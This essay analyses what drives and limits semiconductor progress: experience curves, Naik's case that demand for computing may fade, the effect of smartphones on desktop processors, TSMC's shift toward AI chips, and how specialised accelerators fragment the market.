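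*Double, double, toil and trouble*, which Cross wrote for *The Economist* around 2016, describes a "virtuous circle" that used to drive chip improvement: smaller transistors made better chips, which sold to a larger market and so paid for research into still smaller transistors. At the time, the circle seemed to be breaking. A leading factory cost about $7 billion, and one consultant expected that to pass $16 billion at 5 nanometres, while Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2% higher than in 2011. The chip analyst Linley Gwennap concluded that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint".

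Costs did rise, but so did sales. In the second quarter of 2026, 5-nanometre chips brought in a third of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3-nanometre chips another 30%. TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is larger than Intel's entire 2015 revenue. Much of the money comes from a different market. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounts for 66% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones account for 22%. Gwennap's reasoning about costs was sound, but it is hard to predict who the next buyers will be from the accounts of a company that serves the current ones.

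### The experience curve

Sales can also lower costs more directly, because manufacturers get better at making things they make a lot of. They learn to waste fewer chips, for instance, and to get more wafers out of the same machines. The experience curve describes this with a simple formula:

**unit cost = *a* × cumulative output^(−*b*)**

Cumulative output is everything the industry has made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If, for example, a doubling lowers the cost by 20%, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

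The table is for a hypothetical chip that costs $100 once manufacturers have made the first million. It compares flat sales of a million a year with sales that start at a million and grow by 30% a year.

| End of year | Total made, flat sales | Unit cost | Total made, growing sales | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | $100 | 1 million | $100 |
| 2 | 2 million | $80 | 2.3 million | $76 |
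| 4 | 4 million | $64 | 6.2 million | $56 |
| 8 | 8 million | $51 | 24 million | $36 |
| 16 | 16 million | $41 | 218 million | $18 |

With flat sales, the first 20% cost reduction takes one year, the next takes two, then four, then eight. Each doubling of cumulative production still cuts cost by 20%, but takes twice as long as the last. If sales grow by 30% a year, each reduction eventually takes about 2.6 years. In this model, cost falls exponentially because sales grow exponentially, and constant sales are enough to cause a slowdown.

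There are two problems with applying this to computing. The first is that another explanation fits the same data. If sales grow at a steady rate, cumulative output grows exponentially with time, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage every year produces the same chart. The two explanations make different predictions only when sales growth changes, which is when a forecaster needs to know which is right.

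The other problem is deciding what counts as a unit. If each chip has twice as many transistors as the one sold two years earlier, the total number of transistors ever made keeps doubling about every two years even if chip sales are flat. If the unit is a transistor, learning slows only if buyers want neither more chips nor more transistors per chip.

### Naik's case for fading demand

The fullest case that this could happen is Vipul Naik's LessWrong post *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014), which gives several reasons to doubt that demand would support exponential growth for decades. Naik wrote it in connection with contract work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, but the views were his own.

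He begins from the fact that knowledge is easy to keep. If demand for flights falls, an airline moves its planes to other routes and loses the savings that came from running many flights on one route. If demand for chips falls, manufacturers still know how to make them cheaply, so costs should stay down, although further progress may stall. The experience curve also implies that costs stay down, because it ties them to cumulative output, which can stop growing but cannot shrink.

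Mistaken expectations can also have lasting benefits. The internet bubble of 1998 to 2001 led companies to invest in networks and semiconductors on false premises, and Naik thinks this permanently lowered the prices of both. He isn't defending bubbles, because the money might have done more good elsewhere. But hardware progress over the next few years depends on what investors believe about AI now, and some of the gains would survive even if those beliefs turned out to be wrong.

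Research that makes a product cheaper to produce can be worth more when many people will pay just what it costs now than when a few will pay far more. In Naik's example, a product costs $10 to make, and research could cut that to $5. If 30 rich people buy it for $100 each, the seller already earns $2,700, and the research would add 30 × $5 = $150. If instead 300 people buy it for $10 each, the seller earns nothing without the research, which would add 300 × $5 = $1,500. A $1,000 research project is therefore worth doing only in the second case. People who would pay only $1 add no reason to do the research, because the product would still cost $5 to make.

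From this he argues that progress needs buyers at every intermediate price. Rich people supported the mobile phone market in 1994 and middle-income people did in 2004, and by 2014 phones were cheap enough for many of the poor. If almost nobody had been willing to pay an intermediate price, the industry might never have made phones that cheap. For the same reason, a huge payoff 30 years away won't attract commercial investment unless the products along the way are profitable.

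The example describes incentives to cut costs correctly, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of units sold. Naik acknowledges in a postscript that 300 buyers willing to pay $100 would also make the research worth $1,500. He assumes that sellers usually have to reach poorer buyers to find more customers, which is reasonable for phones but much less so when customers buy in bulk. If 30 data-centre operators each order 100,000 units, a saving of $5 per unit is worth $15 million, the same as if three million people bought one each.

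The example also leaves out people who would pay more than $5 but less than $10. They buy nothing today, but if the cost fell to $5, a thousand of them paying $7 each would add $2,000 in profit. A company that looks only at its existing customers will underestimate what the research is worth.

Exponential progress would be easiest to sustain if people always wanted a fixed multiple of what they had, but Naik thinks people don't behave this way. If they did, someone who could buy a gigabyte of storage for a dollar would want three, and after getting three would want nine just as badly. In the 1990s, Naik constantly ran out of space on a 270-megabyte hard disk, even without any music or photos. By 2013 he had 500 gigabytes and seldom thought about it.

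His other example is the USB flash drive. He paid about $50 for 128 megabytes in 2005 and $32 for two 32-gigabyte drives in 2012, so the price per gigabyte fell roughly 800-fold in seven years. When he asked some friends what they would pay for a terabyte, they said between $45 and $85. At the time, $85 bought about 128 gigabytes, so his friends would have paid little or nothing extra for eight times as much storage.

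This evidence is thin because it comes from one person's computers and a few of his friends. It also concerns storage, and people might stop wanting extra storage sooner than extra speed. The friends wanted the terabyte drive at $45 to $85, so a manufacturer that could make one for $30 would have had customers. Their answers therefore suggest weak demand for expensive high-capacity drives, not a lack of interest in cheaper storage.

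A commenter on the essay raised a more serious objection. Phones and solid-state drives use the same kind of flash memory as USB drives. Many phones still had less than 32 gigabytes of storage, and plenty of people would pay $100 for a one-terabyte solid-state drive. The incentive to improve a component comes from all the products that use it. Naik replied that he didn't know enough about the technology to say whether cheaper memory would lead to better phones.

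Demand from one group of buyers helps another only if both need engineers to solve the same problems. Naik divides flash drives into three groups. For the largest drives, which cost up to $3,000, the difficulty was fitting so much memory into a small case. For drives of 16 to 128 gigabytes, the memory was an important part of the cost. For the smallest drives, fixed production costs such as packaging were important. Cheaper packaging doesn't help someone who wants a terabyte drive, so a large total market may support less progress than its size suggests.

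Leading chip factories are closer to the favourable case. Apple's phone processors and many AI chips use the same 3-nanometre technology from TSMC, so sales of either kind help pay for it. LaPedus describes Apple, Nvidia and others competing for the same limited capacity. But the next generation of lithography machines suits small chips better than the very large ones used for AI. The machines can print finer patterns, but only over half the area at a time, so a manufacturer has to print a large chip in two parts and stitch them together. LaPedus suggests that this is one reason TSMC is holding off on the new machines. 张 reports that the company plans to adopt them from 2030.

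**Do other technologies have to keep up?** Naik considers whether new applications could sustain exponential growth by reviving demand. For example, faster processors might make it useful to keep a complete log of everything a computer does, and people would then want larger disks again. But several technologies would then have to advance together, and a delay in any one would weaken demand for the rest. If five technologies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping pace, all five would do so only 59% of the time.

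Something like this happened in 2026. Expensive memory raised the prices of phones and PCs, so TSMC expected unit sales to grow very little, which also means weaker demand for the processors in them. But the chances are not really independent, because a shortage raises prices, and high prices give companies a reason to fix the shortage. Before committing to his 2026 budget, Wei asked whether there would be enough electricity, turbines, racks and cooling for all the AI chips he planned to make. The cloud companies told him that they had been working on their power supply for five or six years and that his chips were the bottleneck.

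### What if the research money moves elsewhere?

The main reply in the comments on Naik's essay is that weak demand for computers would not stop technological progress in general. People who spend less on computers spend more on something else, and research money shifts too, for instance into biology or energy. The economy keeps growing, better materials and instruments make computer research easier, and eventually a small share of a much larger research budget is enough to bring computing back to where it would have been.

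The commenter estimated the delay by assuming that total research funding grows by 7% a year, doubling about every ten years, and that computing's share is halved for ten years before returning to normal. The commenter concluded that a level of computing due in 30 years would arrive about 1.75 years late. If progress depends on the total amount of research done so far, the correct delay is about 0.9 years.

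The calculation is easiest in units of computing's current annual research budget:

- Over the first ten years, growing budgets would have paid for 14.3 units of research. Halving them loses 7.1 units.
- By year 30, the annual budget has grown to 1.07^30 = 7.6 units.
- Making up the lost 7.1 units at that rate takes 7.1 ÷ 7.6 = 0.94 years, or 0.91 years if the budget keeps growing in the meantime.

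If computing research stopped completely for ten years, the delay would be 1.77 years. The commenter's figure is close to that, so they may have forgotten to halve the loss.

The delay is small mostly because of the 7% growth rate and the assumption that computing regains its share. The table varies these assumptions one or two at a time. The 4.7% rate corresponds to an economy that doubles every 15 years, a figure another participant in the same discussion used.

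| Growth in total research funding | Computing's share | Level originally due in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | halved for 10 years | 30 years | 0.9 years |
| 7% a year | halved for 10 years | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| 4.7% a year | halved for 10 years | 30 years | 1.5 years |
| none | halved for 10 years | 30 years | 5 years |
| 7% a year | halved permanently | 30 years | 9.2 years |
| none | halved permanently | 30 years | 30 years |

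All of these figures assume that a dollar of research buys the same amount of progress whenever someone spends it, which is a strong assumption in the chip industry. If a node takes five to seven years to develop and bring into production, a company with seven times the budget cannot make up a lost decade in a year. Experienced teams may also break up during the slump, and some of what they know is not written down. In the model, progress after the slump is faster than the old trend until computing has caught up. If progress only returned to its old rate, the delay would never shrink.

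The money also probably wouldn't go into other research. TSMC funds its research from its own revenue, and a family that keeps its old laptop for another three years may spend the savings on a holiday. The commenter assumes that society invests a fixed percentage of its resources in science and technology, but other research budgets don't have to grow when chip companies lose sales. If faster computers are a major cause of economic growth, a slump in computing would also reduce the 7%.

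Naik accepted part of the reply. He thought progress could plausibly stall and then resume once other technologies and a richer economy had caught up. But he pointed out that the growth rate might be different afterwards, and that he was writing about specific technologies over about 30 years, not progress in general.

The two sides disagree most about whether demand will recover. The commenter's delay is short only if computing regains its old share after ten years. But the people in Naik's examples already have enough storage, and they wouldn't want more just because ten years had passed. If he is right about them and no new buyers take their place, the rows with a permanent cut apply, and the delay is nine years or more.

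## Did the move to mobile devices slow computing power?

The move from desktop computers to phones is the best-known case of buyers losing interest in raw computing power. Smartphone sales grew from about 120 million in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, to about 1.4 billion in 2015. PC sales peaked in 2011 and then fell for years, while desktop processors almost stopped getting faster. Phones may have contributed to that slowdown, but they did not cause an earlier one that began several years before the iPhone.

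### How phones could slow desktop chips

A phone has no fan and has to run all day on a small battery, so its chip has to use much less power than a desktop's. Cross describes a specialised vision chip that uses less than a watt, about 20% of what a smartphone's chip uses and 1% of what a desktop's uses. This implies around 5 watts for a phone chip and 100 for a desktop chip. If both do the same amount of computation per joule, the desktop chip can be 20 times as fast.

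When a new process node doubles the number of transistors on a chip, a phone designer has good reasons to use the extra ones for something other than a faster processor. Radios, camera circuits and small specialised blocks that do one job and then switch off all improve a phone without draining the battery. Hennessy and Patterson write in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that designers of mobile devices valued chip area and energy efficiency as much as performance.

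The argument also holds that if people spend their money on phones instead of PCs, fewer buyers share the cost of developing the next desktop processor, and chipmakers have less reason to develop it. Intel and AMD's shipments of x86 processors, the family that runs most PCs, peaked at roughly 350 million in 2011.

If the move to mobile devices slowed growth in computing power, desktop processors should have improved more slowly after smartphones became popular, and their progress should have slowed more than that of chips whose buyers still wanted speed.

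### PC sales and processor speeds

PC shipments peaked at 365 million in 2011 (Rosoff, *PC sales hit an eight-year low in 2015*). The market research firm Gartner counted 288.7 million in 2015 (Gartner 2016) and 269.7 million in 2016 (Gartner 2017). Shipments therefore fell 26% in five years, or about 6% a year. Hennessy and Patterson give a steeper fall of almost 10% a year for x86 chips, which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's figures.

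Many of the lost sales came from people who still used a PC but replaced it less often. The research firm IDC attributed the drop in shipments to both longer PC lifecycles and competition from phones in *PC Market Finishes 2015 with Expected Shipments Drop* (2016). When the number of PCs in use is steady, yearly sales equal that number divided by the years each machine lasts. If owners began replacing their PCs every 5.4 years instead of every 4, sales would fall by 26% even if nobody gave up a PC for a phone. Rosoff also mentions a weak economy, tablets and the release of Windows 8 as possible causes.

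PC shipments later rose again. IDC counted 71.9 million PCs shipped in the last quarter of 2015 and 78.5 million in the third quarter of 2025. Shipments then dropped by 20% in a year, but Lilly (2026), in *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come*, attributes this to component shortages, higher prices and earlier stockpiling.

Processor gains shrank over roughly the same period. In a summary of the lecture behind their article, Hennessy and Patterson (2018) say performance grew by 60% a year during what they call the golden age of computer architecture, which began in the 1980s. The technology columnist Roush writes in *What Will the End of Moore's Law Mean for Consumers* that Intel's processors improved by only 10 to 20% a year between 2009 and 2012. In 2018, Hennessy and Patterson reported that single-core performance had improved by 3% in the previous year. Speed doubles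 in about 18 months at 60% annual growth and in about 23 years at 3%.

These numbers fit the mobile hypothesis, but they would look much the same if slow improvement in processors had caused the weak PC sales. When performance grows by 60% a year, a new PC is 6.6 times as fast as a four-year-old one. At 15% a year it is only 1.7 times as fast, and an owner has to wait more than 13 years for a 6.6-fold improvement. Roush's parents used a PC from 2000 for over a decade. He also cites the view that PCs became good enough for many people in the mid-2000s, which would mean that they lost interest in faster machines before they had smartphones.

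In *What Apple's Deal With Intel Says About the End of Moore's Law*, Yu and Cianciolo (2016) also treat the slowdown as a cause of the move to mobile. Intel had just agreed to supply modem chips for the iPhone, and they thought the company was moving into phones because computers would soon stop getting faster.

### Engineers did work harder on saving power

The best evidence that priorities changed comes from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD. They compared two measures of energy efficiency, which they define in an article in Electronic Design. Peak-output efficiency is the number of computations a machine does per unit of electricity when running at full speed. Typical-use efficiency also reflects the long periods when a machine is idle, on standby or asleep.

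Suppose a laptop works at full speed for three minutes of every hour, using 20 watts, and idles at 5 watts for the other 57. Its average power is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75 watts. If engineers reduce the idle power to 0.5 watts, the average falls to about 1.5 watts. The laptop now does the same work with roughly a quarter of the energy, although it is no faster and its efficiency at peak output has not changed.

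"Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey 2015) reports that peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.7 years after 2000, while typical-use efficiency was on course to double about every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020. Peak-output efficiency had doubled at that faster rate for the half century before 2000. Over the twelve years to 2020, the slower rate gives a 22-fold gain and the faster one a 256-fold gain. The roughly 12-fold difference comes from better efficiency when the machine is running below peak output.

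The typical-use figures come from AMD, which benefits from a good result, and those for the later years were only plans when Koomey and Naffziger published them. But Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found typical-use efficiency improving faster over the shorter period from 2008 to 2016 too. Lowering idle power can also only help so much. In the laptop example, even an idle power of zero would leave an average of 1 watt, which only better peak-output efficiency could reduce.

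Engineers clearly put a lot of work into battery life, but it is less clear that this slowed gains in speed. If phones had drawn effort away from performance, peak-output efficiency should have improved more slowly after 2007 than before. But Koomey and Naffziger describe a single rate of improvement from 2000 through the smartphone boom. A rate fitted to such a long period could hide a small change partway through, but probably not a large one.

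### The first slowdown came before the iPhone

Peak-output efficiency grew about 100-fold per decade until the end of the 1990s, then slowed to doubling every 2.7 years, a 13-fold gain per decade. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* attributes the slowdown to the physics of shrinking circuits. Clock speeds stalled in about 2004, when Dennard scaling was failing. That was three years before the iPhone and seven years before PC sales peaked, so falling PC sales cannot have been the reason.

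The loss of rising clock speeds was a big one. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, breaks down about 40 years of progress, during which performance grew by an average of 40% a year, or roughly a millionfold in total:

| Source of improvement | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Clock speed, from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz | 1,300-fold |
| Multiple cores, from 1 to 32 | 32-fold |
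| More instructions completed per clock tick | 10- to 20-fold |
| Handling 64 bits at a time instead of 8 | 4-fold |

Clock speed contributed far more than anything else on the list, and it stopped contributing because of heat.

Experts disagree on when Dennard scaling began to fail. Hennessy and Patterson write that it slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012, which would mean it failed as smartphones were spreading. The National Research Council places the first serious trouble in the early 2000s. Whichever date is right, clock speeds had stopped rising by the mid-2000s.

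Koomey himself did not recognise the slowdown for years. In a talk from around 2010, *Why We Can Expect Ever More Amazing Mobile Computing Devices*, he described efficiency as doubling every 1.5 years up to that point and expected this to continue for at least another five to ten years. By 2015 he dated the slowdown to 2000. Since specialists can miss a slowdown for ten years, it is hard to identify its cause by comparing dates only a few years apart.

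Laptops make the timing less clear too, because their buyers wanted battery life well before 2007. But power also limited machines without batteries, including supercomputers, whose buyers want as much speed as they can get. Roush quotes Peter Kogge, who led a study of supercomputing for the US defence research agency DARPA. Kogge said that a machine 100 times as fast as Blue Waters, a supercomputer that did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would need a good-sized nuclear power plant next door.

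Low-power engineering can increase speed. If heat limits how fast a machine runs, halving the energy per calculation lets it do twice as many calculations per second. In 1996, the supercomputer ASCI Red needed 800,000 watts to reach 1.8 trillion FLOP/s. Ten years later, Sony's PlayStation 3 nominally matched that speed with less than 200 watts. Work that reduces the energy a phone's processor uses per calculation can therefore help data centres too. Reducing idle power helps them much less, since their owners try to keep expensive chips busy.

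### Phones helped to pay for new process nodes

The leading manufacturer makes chips for phones and for faster computers on the same process nodes, so money spent on phones is not lost to faster computers. The financial half of the argument would hold if phone chips came from separate factories and used separate technology.

Smartphones accounted for about 45% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2018, compared with 32% for high-performance computing (TSMC, 2019). TSMC first gave a quarterly split by type of product in its *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, from TSMC's management report.

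| Period | Smartphones | High-performance computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, full year | 45% | 32% | TSMC |
| Q1 2019 | 47% | 29% | TSMC |
| Q3 2025 | 30% | 57% | TSMC |
| Q4 2025 | 32% | 55% | TSMC |
| Q1 2026 | 26% | 61% | TSMC |
| Q2 2026 | 22% | 66% | TSMC |
| Q3 2026 | 21% | 68% | Market Business News |

In the first quarter of 2019, smartphones were TSMC's largest source of income by a wide margin. Its newest node, 7 nanometres, brought in 22% of wafer revenue and depended heavily on smartphones. When demand for high-end phones dipped after the holiday season, customers in other markets could not fill the gap, and TSMC cut 7-nanometre production so much that its gross margin fell by nearly 4 percentage points.

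TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2018 Q4 法說會逐字稿* attributes strong early demand for the same node to both mobile and high-performance computing. Once the node existed, TSMC could sell it more widely. In April 2019, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the 7-nanometre family and the coming 5-nanometre node would let the company serve data centres, PCs and tablets. He correctly expected high-performance computing to be TSMC's most important source of growth over the next five years.

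The smartphone share of TSMC's revenue has since fallen by more than half, but revenue from smartphone chips has risen. TSMC's total revenue grew from $7.1 billion in the first quarter of 2019 to $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its smartphone revenue rose from about $3.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $2.1 billion to $31.8 billion. The first quarter of 2019 was weak, so these comparisons exaggerate the growth somewhat.

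Tom's Hardware also calls high-performance computing a somewhat ambiguous category. It includes PC processors and networking chips as well as AI accelerators, so a rise in its share doesn't measure AI alone, and its 2019 share covers more than PCs.

Chips for phones and larger computers still share manufacturing technology. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC began to earn revenue from Apple's A19 chips for phones and M5 chips for laptops and desktops, all made on the same version of its 3-nanometre process. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes its coming A14 process as optimised for high-performance computing, smartphones and AI (TSMC).

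Intel, by contrast, designed most of its processors and made them in its own factories, so the phone boom helped pay for TSMC's nodes but did little for Intel's. The move to mobile could therefore have hurt Intel, the main supplier of PC processors, even while it helped the chip industry as a whole.

### Desktop processors after 2015

Intel still had enough money, at least at first. Between 2011 and 2015, PC shipments fell by 21%, but Intel's revenue grew by 2% and its yearly research spending rose from about $8 billion to about $12 billion. Its technology still fell behind schedule. Cross reports that Intel's first 14-nanometre chips reached the market nearly a year late, in 2014, that its 10-nanometre node had slipped to 2017, and that analysts blamed technological problems. A supercomputing expert told Cross that the industry's shared technology roadmap had by then been too optimistic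 for a decade.

But weak demand could have had a delayed effect, because a new node takes five years or more to develop. If Intel had reacted to the 2011 peak in PC sales by lowering its ambitions, buyers would have noticed from about 2016. This fits the timing of the second slowdown, in CPU performance per dollar after 2015.

Many buyers of graphics chips (GPUs) still wanted more speed. Sales of high-end gaming PCs were growing even as the overall PC market had the steepest decline in its history (TechSpot, 2016). If fading demand for speed explained the second slowdown, GPUs should have largely escaped it.

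In Coyle and Hampton's data, yearly growth in performance per dollar fell after 2015 by 18 percentage points for GPUs and by about 17 for CPUs on the two throughput tests. CPUs lost more as a proportion of their earlier growth and also did worse on the average of all four tests, so a cause specific to PCs, such as the move to mobile devices, may have contributed. But the similar losses suggest a cause common to both kinds of chip, such as the rising cost of new nodes.

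This comparison is imperfect because the GPU figures use theoretical peak speed and the CPU figures use benchmarks. GPU prices also rose when cryptocurrency miners and AI developers competed for the same chips, so strong demand may have made GPUs look worse.

The slow progress of PC processors was a poor guide to the hardware that AI would use. Yu and Cianciolo concluded from Intel's difficulties and the approaching limits of silicon that the arrival of superintelligent machines "has now been postponed". But GPU performance per dollar still grew about twice as fast as CPU performance per dollar after 2015, and AI developers were already moving to GPUs. AI accelerators later improved much faster than PC processors had.

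Weak competition is another plausible cause. Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores for about a decade, until AMD released an eight-core rival in 2017 and Intel responded with six cores the same year. Intel could evidently have offered more cores earlier. But CPU throughput per dollar grew by only 10 to 12% a year in Coyle and Hampton's last period, which runs to 2022 and includes several years of renewed competition. Pandemic shortages raised prices near the end of that period, which may have hidden some of the benefit of competition.

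Apple's experience also shows that physical limits were not the only cause of Intel's stall. In 2020, Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Mac computers with its own M1, which was developed from its phone chips and was fast enough for a laptop. Phone chips had improved rapidly partly because they started out slower and had easy improvements left to make. But a low-power design still caught up with Intel's, so designing for batteries did not prevent processors from becoming fast.

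Physics is the best explanation for the slowdown that began between 2000 and 2005. These data cannot separate the effects of physics, demand and competition on the slowdown after 2015, because Intel had trouble with its factories, its PC customers were replacing machines less often, and its main rival was weak, all within a few years. Shipment figures don't show whether people kept an old PC because they had a phone or because a new PC was hardly any faster. TSMC's revenue split begins in 2018, after both slowdowns had started, so it cannot show how much phones contributed to earlier nodes. Intel's internal budgets from about 2005 onwards would be better evidence. They would show whether Intel moved engineers from fast processors to low-power ones, and whether it chose to delay new nodes or failed to deliver them on time.

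## What happens when chip design follows AI instead of consumers?

AI companies have replaced PC and phone buyers as the most important customers for advanced chips. AI chips have kept improving quickly, while other users have had slower progress and, since late 2025, higher prices. Investment in better hardware now depends heavily on AI spending, which could fall.

### How specialised chips weaken general-purpose ones

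Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, described the economics of this shift before most of it had happened. They start from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's idea of a "general purpose technology", which is so widely useful that better products and larger markets can drive each other for decades. The cycle of growing sales and better chips that Cross described is an example.

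The cycle can also run in reverse, which Thompson and Spanuth call a fragmenting cycle. If general-purpose processors improve more slowly, owners replace their computers less often, and people with demanding work move to specialised chips. That leaves fewer buyers to pay for better general-purpose processors, which slows progress further and makes more users leave.

Something similar happened to electric motors. About a century ago, Hamilton Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive various household appliances. If its power per dollar had grown as fast as processor speed, homes might still use one standard motor for everything. It grew more slowly, and appliances now have different motors, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender.

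### When is a specialised chip worth designing?

Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general-purpose ones, each used for four years. A general-purpose chip costs $50 to manufacture, plus about $50 for its share of fixed costs such as design. A specialised chip also costs $50 to manufacture, but its fixed cost, about $30 million on an older process node, is spread over far fewer chips.

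Two formulas give the break-even point:

**T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (κ × N))**

**break-even speed-up = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))**

Here *m* is the four years of use, *F* is the fixed cost of the specialised chip, κ is the $50 manufacturing cost, *N* is the number of specialised chips made, and λ is the yearly growth in the price-performance of general-purpose processors. *T* is how many years of general-purpose chips the buyer could get for the price of one specialised chip. The second formula gives the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, as a multiple of their starting speed.

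Suppose a company makes 81,000 specialised chips. Each must cover $370 of the fixed cost, so it costs $420, or 4.2 times as much as a general-purpose chip. The same money would keep a buyer supplied with general-purpose chips for about 17 years. If those improve by 8% a year, their average speed over that time is about twice that of the first one, so a specialised chip breaks even if it is twice as fast as the first one. If they improve by 48% a year, the specialised chip has to be about 110 times as fast.

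Both rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors, which implies that price-performance grew by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. The table gives Thompson and Spanuth's results for the fastest and slowest periods, with the values of *T* that their formula implies.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Implied years of use | Chips needed at 8% a year | Implied years of use |
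|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

The implied years of use are a serious weakness, because nobody keeps a chip for 82 years, or even 17. If the buyer replaces both kinds of chip every four years and can run several general-purpose chips side by side, the specialised chip pays off whenever its speed-up exceeds the ratio of its price to that of a general-purpose chip. A twofold speed-up then requires 200,000 chips to pay off, however fast general-purpose processors are improving.

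The rate at which general-purpose processors improve still matters, partly because a new design takes time. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU, an accelerator for neural networks. Over 15 months, general-purpose processors improve 1.6-fold at the faster rate and 1.1-fold at the slower one. A design that starts with a twofold advantage would therefore need sales of about 410,000 chips in the first case and 230,000 in the second. Slower progress favours specialisation, but probably by much less than the twelvefold difference in the table.

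The results also depend on the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth put it at $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018. Using that figure multiplies the number of chips needed by 2.7 in every case but doesn't change the implied years of use. Rewriting software can cost even more. At their estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office (45 million lines) adds about $500 million. This expense discourages users from switching and, once they have switched, from going back.

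Speed-ups are uncertain too, since many of the estimates come from companies that sell the chips. Nvidia reported that GPUs sped up some physics programs 5-fold and an image-recognition network more than 35-fold. Researchers at Intel, which sells the competing CPUs, objected that such comparisons often use poorly optimised CPU software. They found that with better software, GPUs had 2.5 times the throughput of CPUs.

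### The fast lane and the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own rapidly improving chips and a "slow lane" of applications that stay on general-purpose processors. An application suits the fast lane if its calculations can run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little memory access per calculation, and tolerate low numerical precision.

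Neural networks fit this description well, and their first accelerators existed because people who played video games had paid for them. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, which ran on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the previous year. AlexNet's developers did not need to find buyers for 100,000 new chips, since GPUs were already on sale for graphics.

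Demand soon became large enough to justify chips designed for AI alone. In 2013, Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice the company's data-centre capacity. Google developed the TPU instead, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars, and claimed a performance gain equal to seven years of Moore's law.

AI now dominates Nvidia's sales. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*), and $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion in the next quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). The later quarter's data-centre revenue would pay for more than two million accelerators at $50,000 each. Under Thompson and Spanuth's formula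 at the slower rate, even a design with a fixed cost of $500 million would need only 1.35 million chips to be worthwhile for a twofold speed-up, or 450,000 for a tenfold one.

Applications are in the slow lane if they gain little from specialised chips or have too few users to pay for them. Databases are widely used but hard to speed up by running steps in parallel. If a customer with $125 makes two $100 withdrawals at once, a computer that checks them in parallel may approve both. Climate modelling could in principle use a specialised chip, but it has few users. Other groups are large enough only if thousands of small users agree on a design, although cloud companies can help by buying accelerators and renting them out.

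Specialised and general-purpose chips have diverged, with price-performance growing much faster for GPUs than for CPUs after 2015. But specialised chips cannot have caused the original slowdown in general-purpose processors. Thompson and Spanuth's own figures show that growth had already fallen from 48% to 29% a year by 2004–2008, several years before AlexNet. Customers leaving for accelerators may have made the later slowdown worse, but rising factory costs and Intel's technical problems would have slowed CPUs at the same time.

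Thompson and Spanuth also expected fragmentation to slow the development of new process nodes. They estimated that the fixed costs of leading-edge manufacturing were rising by 13% a year while the chip market grew by 5%. Companies had responded by leaving the business, which reduced the number with a leading-edge factory from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 in 2014–2016. If these trends continued, the market would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032, and building a new factory for each node would use up all the revenue from leading-edge chips. They concluded that manufacturers would have to release new nodes much less often. Many of their interviewees doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worthwhile.

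The industry did go further, and TSMC now earns most of its wafer revenue from 5- and 3-nanometre chips. The forecast underestimated how much the market would grow. Nvidia's sales in its October 2026 quarter equal an annual rate of $463 billion, compared with $343 billion for the entire chip industry in 2016. Thompson and Spanuth also expected specialised chips to reduce demand for the newest nodes, because many of them are cheaper to make on older nodes. Instead, AI accelerators became some of the biggest sources of demand for the newest nodes.

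General-purpose processors can use those nodes too, so AI spending also supports part of the slow lane. It also directly increases demand for some general-purpose processors. Nvidia sells a data-centre CPU called Vera, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its next financial year. But better manufacturing helps consumers only if chipmakers have enough capacity left to make consumer chips.

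### Memory went to data centres

Phones, PCs and AI accelerators all need DRAM. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips so that data can move faster. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) reports that demand from AI data centres had outgrown supply by late 2025. A year later, AI orders and multi-year contracts tied up about half of memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), a summary of IDC's December forecast.

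| IDC figures, December 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

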